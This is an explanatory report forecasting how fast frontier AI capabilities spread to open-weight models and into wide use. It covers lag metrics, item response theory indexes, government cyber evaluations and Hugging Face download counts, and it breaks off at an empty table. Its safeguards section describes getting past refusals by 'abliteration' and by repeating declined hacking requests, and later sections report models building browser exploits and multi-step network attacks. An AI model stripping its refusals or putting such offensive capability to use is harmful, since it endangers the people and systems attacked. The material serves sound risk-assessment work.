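# Forecasting how quickly frontier AI capabilities reach openly available models in wide use

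## What is being forecast

Frontier AI models are the most capable models that developers have released by a given date. Most are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, computer code or commands for other software. The leading companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers, the strongest of them now Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run. In 2026 the best downloadable models were some months behind the frontier. Forecasting how fast a capability spreads beyond its first developers' control requires estimating when a downloadable model will match the frontier one and how long it will then take for many people to start running it.

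### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training is very expensive, but copying the result is cheap because the weights are only a set of files. Even a large model's weights can fit on an ordinary external hard drive. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

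An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever its licence and even if its training data is secret. "Open-source" is a looser label. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids it because many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch. For questions of control, the availability of the weights matters most. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

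A closed model is one that people can use only through an interface its developer controls. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can monitor use, often with classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag dangerous requests or answers. It can also block requests, train the model to decline them, and ban users. It can withdraw the model, or replace it with a safer version once someone finds a weakness.

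Most safeguards permanently stop working once a model's weights are published, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, and no one can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The published model keeps its trained refusals, but anyone with the weights can often remove them easily. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes the same point and names one method, "abliteration", which strips out a model's refusal behaviour. Sometimes repeating the request is enough. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, declined some of AISI's hacking exercises, the testers tried again a few times and it complied.

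An incident in July 2026 shows that refusals meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face, which runs the main online library of downloadable models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems by an autonomous AI agent. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attack logs to frontier models through commercial interfaces. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. No provider could block their requests to a model they ran themselves, and the same would have been true for an attacker.

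### Three ways to run an open-weight model

Developers still control some uses of a model after publishing its weights, because many people use the developer's own service instead of downloading the files. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June, three days before it published the weights. On that service, Z.ai has the same powers as the developer of a closed model, but users who dislike them can use the model elsewhere.

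Elsewhere usually means a third-party host, a company that loads the weights onto its own servers and sells access. The day after the weights came out, Willison found nine hosts offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models and providers. OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page for the model later listed 24. A host can monitor or ban its own customers, or drop the model, but with two dozen hosts available, a ban by one does little to stop someone from using the model.

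Z.ai has tried to keep some control over companies that host its next model, GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3*, a reading of the licence by the technology company noze, the one important condition is that a business selling access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if its group revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. This applies to the largest cloud companies, but not to smaller hosts or people who run the model for themselves.

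Those people download the files and run them on private hardware, meaning machines they administer. The software is free and well documented; the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.2* gives a single command that starts a private server. The hardware is harder to obtain, because a model of this size needs several data-centre processors, though compression helps. According to noze, volunteers had released a range of compressed versions within eight days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and one set already had 74,544 downloads. The barrier is even lower for capabilities that a smaller model can match. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of that research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

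Uncontrolled deployment means running a model where no developer or provider can monitor use, refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Of the three ways of running a model, only private hardware fully meets this definition. When CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers it administered itself, the cloud company could still have closed the account. But the company only rents out the computer and plays no part in answering prompts, so a rented machine is much closer to private hardware than to a host.

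### Two delays and their sum

Take some level of capability, and let *C* be the date on which a closed model first reaches it. Let *O* be the date on which the weights of an open-weight model at that level become available, and *U* the date on which use of that open-weight model passes some stated threshold. The capability lag is *O* − *C* and the uptake lag is *U* − *O*. The total lag is the whole stretch from *C* to *U*:

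*U* − *C* = (*O* − *C*) + (*U* − *O*)

or, in words, total lag = capability lag + uptake lag.

Separating the two parts is useful because they have different causes. The first depends on how fast developers of open-weight models catch up and on whether they publish. The second depends on users, hosts and hardware. Measuring only the first shows when wide use became possible, not when it happened.

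A model's capability lag depends on which capability is measured. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which are short exercises in particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, so the lag on those tasks was about four months. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, but its overall abilities were closer to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which makes the overall lag six months.

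The date *O* also needs care, because developers often sell a model as a service before they publish its weights. For GLM-5.2 the interval was three days. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), planned to hold the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It published them on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement. During such an interval the model is still closed by the definition above, and the capability lag continues to grow. Eleven days are a small part of a lag of several months, but if developers began holding weights back for three months, dating a model by its announcement would seriously understate the lag.

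The date when GLM-5.2 came into wide use depends on the test chosen. Nine hosts had it within a day. Hugging Face was making serious use of a private copy within a month, since it published its account on 16 July. A few days later Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects about open-weight models, said in a podcast, *Open models recap*, that people he met in San Francisco told him they used the model for part of their programming work. Any of these could count as the end of the uptake lag, which makes the total lag four or five months. A stricter test, such as regular use by some share of all programmers, would make it longer, but we can't tell from these facts by how much.

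The uptake lag of one model will not carry over to the next either. Lambert guessed that people might need an extra month to adapt Kimi K3 and use it at scale, because it is much larger than GLM-5.2. His guest Florian Brand was less sure. He said that hosts now often receive the weights before the public does, and that the necessary software is ready days or weeks ahead, whereas a year earlier developers had released the files and left everyone else to work out how to use them.

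Models also replace one another quickly, so a forecast about a capability should add up the use of every open-weight model at or above the chosen level. Otherwise a capability can appear to fade while more people are using it. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, with data to 9 September 2026, GLM-5.3 was tenth by text processed and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash was third. GLM-5.2 was no longer in the top ten, but this did not necessarily mean that its capabilities had become rarer, because Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in the company's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on a benchmark of building software exploits, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

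### How wide is wide enough

"Widely run" needs a numerical threshold, and the right one depends on the harm in question. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) offers one candidate measure, which divides a model's downloads by the median for the ten most downloaded models of similar size. A score of 1 means the model is on course to join that top ten. Adjusting for size makes sense when comparing releases, because small models attract far more downloads than big ones. The score works less well as a risk threshold, because the median changes with the market and the same score could mean a few thousand copies in one size class and millions in another.

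Some harms require only one capable attacker. For these, the uptake lag shrinks to the time the attacker needs to download the files and set up the machines, so the total lag is hardly longer than the capability lag. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox users after a security fix was published but before the update reached their computers. Using the published fixes, the model built working exploits for six releases of the browser, each needing only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 apiece. A single competent criminal with that much money could do the same. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. It concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone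 directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so this result falls some way short of breaking into a bank.

Other effects, such as a rise in the overall volume of online fraud or a change in how firms hire programmers, depend on how many people or firms adopt the model. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users unknowingly weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own purposes, and the number of such accidents should grow with the number of people adapting models. A release date is little help in predicting when these effects will occur, and the uptake lag may be the longer part of the total lag.

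It also matters who the users are. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a defence that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who calls that overstated and says that attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about their own cases. Attackers and defenders would then have different uptake lags, and an average over all users would hide the difference that decides how much harm follows. The capability lag also gives defenders some time to prepare before the same abilities arrive without safeguards.

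Which of the three ways of running a model should count also depends on the harm being forecast. A criminal whom any careful host would ban needs a careless host or a private copy, so a forecast of that danger should mainly count models run on private hardware. For effects on employment, it doesn't matter whose servers run the model.

### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, measure the capability lag. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Downloads are the usual measure of uptake, but they are noisy because Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files as a download, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Routing telemetry records how many tokens, the small units of text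 that models read and write, each model has processed for customers of a service such as OpenRouter. Hosting data show which companies offer a model, at what price and sometimes in what volume. For example, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the traffic of one host, Fireworks, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

Private copies are the hardest to track. A download may show that someone received the files, but no one else has a record of the prompts that person then types on a private machine.

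## Measuring how far open models trail closed ones

The capability lag is easier to measure than the uptake lag, because testers can give a closed model and an open-weight one the same tasks soon after each comes out. But it is hard to decide when two models are equally capable, because they can tie on one test and differ widely on another. Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about two months to ten.

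### Merging many benchmarks into one score

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show why one benchmark is not enough to measure the gap. On a mock mathematics contest for strong high-school students, the model scored 98.6%, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 97.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The contest had become too easy to separate strong models, so on its own it would suggest that GLM-5.2 had almost no lag. Very hard tests fail to separate weaker models, which all score near zero. SemiAnalysis argues that using one set of benchmarks for models of every period is a mistake, because each benchmark belongs to its own era.

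Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gets round much of this. It uses one set of exam results to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI applies it to models by giving each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is then

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, which in CAISI's case came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If a few are tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, so models that were never tested on the same task can still be compared. CAISI scales its results so that a 400-point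 increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it ten times in eleven.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) belongs to the same family. It predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark as σ(*a*(*θ* − *δ*)), where the extra number *a* allows some benchmarks to separate models more sharply than others. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

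Scores on such a scale can change after a model's release because each new batch of results changes the fit. Epoch AI scored Moonshot's July 2025 model, Kimi K2, at 134.84 in its October 2025 data, but had raised the score to 140.60 by May 2026. GPT-5 stayed at 150, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 9 although neither model had changed. Part of the shift may come from Epoch now giving each model one score instead of scoring each setting separately. Lags measured with different editions of the index are therefore hard to compare.

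### Epoch's estimate of May 2026

Epoch AI estimated the general lag by averaging the gap on each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and compared it with the successive record-holders, the models that had each been the best in the world when they came out. The gap was the number of days since the most recent date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.

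Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch needed a test for whether one model was "significantly better" than another. It used a bootstrap, which simulates having slightly different data. Epoch drew benchmark scores at random from the real ones, putting each back before the next draw, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. It then recalculated the whole index from the new set. Repeating this many times gave each model a range of slightly different scores.

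Epoch used a paired comparison, comparing the two models' scores within each repeat. Some random draws shift the whole scale up or down, which moves both scores together and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Comparing two separate error ranges would count that shift twice. Epoch treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the repeats.

This rule is generous because it counts an open-weight model as level even if it loses 94 repeats out of 100. The average gap was four months under this rule and six months when Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher. Four months is therefore close to the shortest lag the data allow, and six is the better central guess.

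These are horizontal gaps on a chart of capability against date. Epoch also measured the vertical gap, the difference between the best model of any kind and the best open-weight model on the same day. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The October 2025 analysis found a horizontal gap of three months and a vertical gap of about 7 points. It covered almost three years, starting in January 2023, while the later analysis covered five months, and the index changed between the two. The increase from three months to four is too small to establish that open-weight models were falling further behind.

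### One model, four lags

Three scores from Epoch's table show how much the counting rule matters. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.60. That is above GPT-5 (150.00, released on 7 August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45, released on 18 November 2025).

| Where the count starts | Date | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the last of these closed models that it beats | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
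| A straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro reaches 151.60 | 24 September 2025 | 6.8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro, the first of them that beats it | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| GPT-5.2, if Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro count as tied | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |

Any other record-holder released between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro would shift these dates. With these models, the capability lag as defined earlier is five months, because Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach Kimi K2.6's level. Epoch's strict rule would also give five months on the day of release, since GPT-5 held the record until the day before Gemini 3 Pro appeared. The 8.4-month figure instead measures how long it took for GPT-5's own level to appear in Kimi K2.6, so it is more useful to someone worried about a particular thing that GPT-5 could do.

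The last row shows the effect of the generous rule. Epoch's uncertainty range is about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and about 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro. These ranges overlap so much that Kimi K2.6 could well come out ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the repeats. The count would then start no earlier than the release of GPT-5.2, which scored 153.72.

The same choices explain why Epoch's headline figures seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points should take 8/14 of a year, or almost seven months, rather than four. Counting near-ties as ties accounts for two of the missing months, as the strict rule shows. Most of the rest is probably because released models improve in jumps, while 14 points a year describes a straight line drawn through them. The line passes each level some time before a released model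 reaches it, and in the table this accounts for 1.8 months.

The line is still useful, though, because a developer that released a model scoring 153 in November probably had one scoring 151 internally before that. The seven-month lag is the better estimate for measuring from when a capability first existed, while the six-month lag is better for measuring from when customers could first use it.

### The lag between releases

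A lag also depends on the day of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and measured the time since the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score as the open one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, but by then the lag had grown to 93 days.

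The gap therefore grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out. Lags measured at release are its low points. Raschka's other release-day lags include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Epoch's average also covers the days between releases, so it should be longer even if both indexes ranked every model identically. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. A forecast that assumed Chinese developers would stop publishing weights would have to start from roughly that lag.

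The indexes also rank some models differently. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same counting rule to another Artificial Analysis index and matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. CAISI's tests matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which is three months older than GPT-5.4. Across the 23 models that had set a record among open-weight models, yaroslavvb's lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024.

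Trends drawn from a single index are fragile for the same reason. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lag on one index to zero on the date in the title, then showed that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

The length of task a model can handle is a more directly meaningful measure. METR, an independent evaluator, times skilled people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. It estimated that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla also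 reported an ECI gap of five points on 1 September 2026, which at 14 points a year is again a little over four months.

Other skills spread more slowly. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best scores on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

### Public and private benchmarks

Most of these estimates rely at least partly on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read. The questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer can deliberately tune the model to them. Either way, the model's score rises more than its ability does. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the gap may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret, plausibly because open-weight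 developers tune harder to the public ones.

A 2026 comparison measured how far open-weight models lagged closed ones on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, so each of those counted as a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such crossings, the lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

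This is the strongest evidence that the usual figures are too short, but it has weaknesses. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the analysts had to decide whether the first model recorded crossing a threshold was plausibly the first to do so. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, for most of these judgements and overruled it in some cases. Hosting may also have distorted the private results. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a faulty setup at the host can make a model look worse than it is. Closed developers also had some access to a few of the nominally private tests, which would make their lead look larger than it was.

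CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 avoids the hosting problem because its staff ran the model themselves. They first checked that they could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public tests. According to Z.ai, the model's coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 had come out two months earlier, so the lag in coding would have been at most two months. On PortBench, which is private, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below Opus 4.6, which puts the lag above four months. GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software, where it scored 75.3% against 87.1%, than on PortBench, where it scored 41.7% against 60.7%.

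PortBench may also be harder, which would create some of the extra gap even if nobody had tuned a model to a benchmark. Results from one model on two benchmarks aren't enough to separate these explanations. Still, faulty hosting can't explain this result, and it points in the same direction as the larger comparison. The lag could be even longer for ordinary work, because developers train on the kinds of problems that make good benchmarks, and closed developers have more paying customers to learn from. There is little data on that last point.

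### Hacking skills

Governments have tested hacking more closely than any other dangerous capability. In July 2026 AISI compared open-weight and closed models on two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suited to a technical person without security training, 25 to someone with one to three years' experience, 19 to someone with three to ten years, and 8 to an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

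The four-month lag comes from GLM-5.2 matching Claude Opus 4.6, which it did at all four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on the same day as Opus 4.6, did about as well. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The matches stayed the same when the institute raised the token limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. The main range, "The Last Ones", involves the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts. The network has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

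The published range of four to seven months reflects the results of these two tests, not a margin of error. AISI puts less weight on the longer figure because it had fewer ranges than tasks. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may just lose track of a long job. The earlier figure of six to ten months came from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

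The main bias here makes the lag look too long. A model performs better when testers adapt their instructions and software to it, which they call elicitation. AISI did no such tuning for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with a private copy can spend as long as they like on this tuning.

Price raises a similar problem, because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens and token prices differ. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with $85 could buy one run of Opus 4.6 or about seventy of V4-Pro. Seventy attempts by a weaker model may still all fail at the same step, so we can't tell how much the lag would shrink if every model had the same dollar budget.

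A model's measured ability clearly depends on its token budget. When the security group Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the length of hacking task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The article also gives the group's estimate that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months on a set of 291 tasks.

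None of these results showed whether open-weight models would soon match the closed models of April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in July but left most of the April jump unmatched. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, which put GLM-5.2 at 24%. On the range, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

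GLM-5.3 closed much of the remaining gap in August. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for it, less than three points below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. The testers differ, but Z.ai's 24.4% for GLM-5.2 is close to the official figures, so its scoring does not look inflated. If the comparison holds, the lag on this benchmark was between four and five months. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, Z.ai's model card lists GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5, at 84.5 against 83.8, though the closed models are still better at exploiting the flaws.

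Broader measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's Cyber ECI, a version of the index for hacking skills, at a level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 complex multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Open-weight models seem to catch up sooner on separate skills than on long attacks that combine them, as AISI also found with GLM-5.2.

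### Levels no open model has reached

All these lags are for capability levels that an open-weight model has already reached. For levels that none has reached, only a minimum lag is known. In the July tests, the most capable closed models achieved arbitrary code execution, the power to run any program on the victim's machine, in an average of 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. If the lag is counted from Mythos Preview in April, the July results show only that it will be at least three months.

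Statisticians would call a capability that open models haven't matched yet a censored case. Leaving such cases out biases the average lag downwards, because the capabilities that spread fastest enter the data first. If closed models reach two levels of capability in January, and open-weight models match one after four months but still haven't matched the other after ten, the average lag without the censored case is four months. The true average must be at least seven.

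Epoch, Raschka and the comparison of 17 benchmarks all avoid this error by looking backwards. They measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model, so they use only levels that open models have already reached. This gives a fair comparison between years but doesn't show how long today's frontier capabilities will stay closed. By Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 on 3 December 2026. The lag for every level between those scores was censored, because open models had not yet reached it.

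The gap in code execution may already have closed. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic sells a competing model and has an interest in how the public sees open-weight ones, but Epoch's Firefox tests support the finding.

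The date a lag starts is less certain than the date it ends. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of putting it on general sale, and it must have had the model in some form before announcing it. Developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. Every lag in this section would be longer if counted from the day a capability first existed inside a company, but only the company knows by how much.

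## What download counts show

Estimates of the uptake lag usually start from downloads. Hugging Face publishes a running count for each model, so anyone can track a model's downloads from its release. These counts work fairly well for comparing models of similar size and age, but they are a poor guide to how many people run a model. The total across all models mostly reflects small ones that are far less capable than frontier models.

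### How Hugging Face counts

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site measures downloads by counting requests for particular "query files", by default a short settings file called config.json. A large model consists of dozens of files, so counting every file would record one download as dozens. The count includes HEAD requests, which ask for details about a file without fetching it. A program that already has the weights and only checks for updates can therefore register as a new download.

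According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, everything one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as a single download. The rule for models doesn't merge repeated requests, so a program that loads a model a hundred times a day can add a hundred downloads.

Much of this traffic is automatic. Programmers often set up tests that run whenever someone changes a program's code, and some of these tests download a small model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Its tests keep downloading OPT-125M, an old and tiny model that hardly anyone uses. Some people also download a model repeatedly just to raise its count, according to *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025).

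Other errors make the count too low. A company can download a model once, keep a copy on its own servers and serve millions of customers from it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) also notes that Hugging Face's count omits downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. The report found that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's data within about a month of its release without a matching rise in downloads.

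These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different models. Automated tests mostly inflate the counts of small models, which load quickly and with little compute. When hosts serve users from stored copies, the uncounted use is mostly of large models, which few people can run themselves.

Hugging Face's all-time download counts sometimes fall, which they should never do. In June 2026 a forum user noticed that the count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro had dropped from 6.69 million to 6.00 million in five days. A staff member replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*). Anyone estimating daily downloads from the change in the total would have got negative numbers.

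### Two ways to clean the data

Outsiders can't remove repeat downloads from the counts, because the public figures contain nothing about users. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes logs that replace each user's identity with a code, which would make it possible to remove repeats, but organisations can buy these logs only for their own models.

Longpre's team, which included Hugging Face staff, had access to the internal records. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

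Old models still had implausibly high counts because outdated software kept loading them without really using them. The team added a second filter, which counts a download only if the model is less than a year old. This is reasonable for identifying popular new models, but it hides slow adoption. A hospital that takes fourteen months to approve and install a model would never appear in the data. The daily limit is also fairly loose, since someone who loads the same model every working day still counts about 250 times a year.

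Even so, cleaning the data changes the results a great deal. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most downloaded was DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, at 2.8% of downloads. Praas and colleagues also note that large models do much better when each user counts only once.

National shares also differ between the raw and cleaned data. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table of raw counts in which Chinese developers have 44.2% of downloads of popular new models and American developers have 27.9%. In the cleaned data, the shares are 17.1% and 15.8%. Removing repeat downloads probably explains only part of the difference. Individual users have 13.9% of downloads in the raw table and 33.8% in the cleaned one, so the two may differ in whether an adapted model counts towards its adapter or its original developer.

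To clean the data, Lambert and Brand track only about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They also filtered out days with abnormal spikes. If a model gets fewer than 1,000 downloads on a quarter of days and more than 1,400 on another quarter, the middle range is 400 downloads wide. Their filter allows 2.5 times that width beyond the range, so it would treat any day above 2,400 downloads as an outlier. This catches a sudden burst of automated requests, but not a test that loads the model 1,200 times every day.

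The filter also covers only data up to July 2025, and Lambert and Brand add later downloads unfiltered. Their total rose sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026, but some of this growth may come from the change of method.

The data from Longpre and colleagues are closer to a count of people, but they end in August 2025, before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the other open-weight models nearest the frontier in 2026. Only the noisier public counts are available for those models.

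### Small models take most of the downloads

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, compared with 32.8 million for all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

Download counts are even more lopsided when they cover all kinds of models, including the embedding models that Lambert and Brand leave out. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports that, among models that state their size, those under one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for about 1%. If downloads of those large models tripled, the overall total would rise by about 2%, which is less than the errors in the count. One small embedding model, several years old, was downloaded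 about 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026. No model published that year made the top 25.

The typical downloaded model is still small. According to Hugging Face (2026), the median size rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025. The mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion over the same period, but a minority of downloads of very large models pulled it up, so it is a poor guide to the typical download.

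We can therefore learn very little from total downloads about the spread of frontier-level capabilities. But small models matter for older capabilities, because they eventually match what frontier models could do some time ago. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, speeds this up. DeepSeek used it to make a 32-billion-parameter model from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and by May 2026 the small model had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1. Counting only R1 would miss about half of the two models' combined downloads.

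### Models above 250 billion parameters

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are mostly in the largest size class that Lambert and Brand use, above 250 billion parameters. These were its ten most downloaded models on 23 May 2026:

| Model | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|
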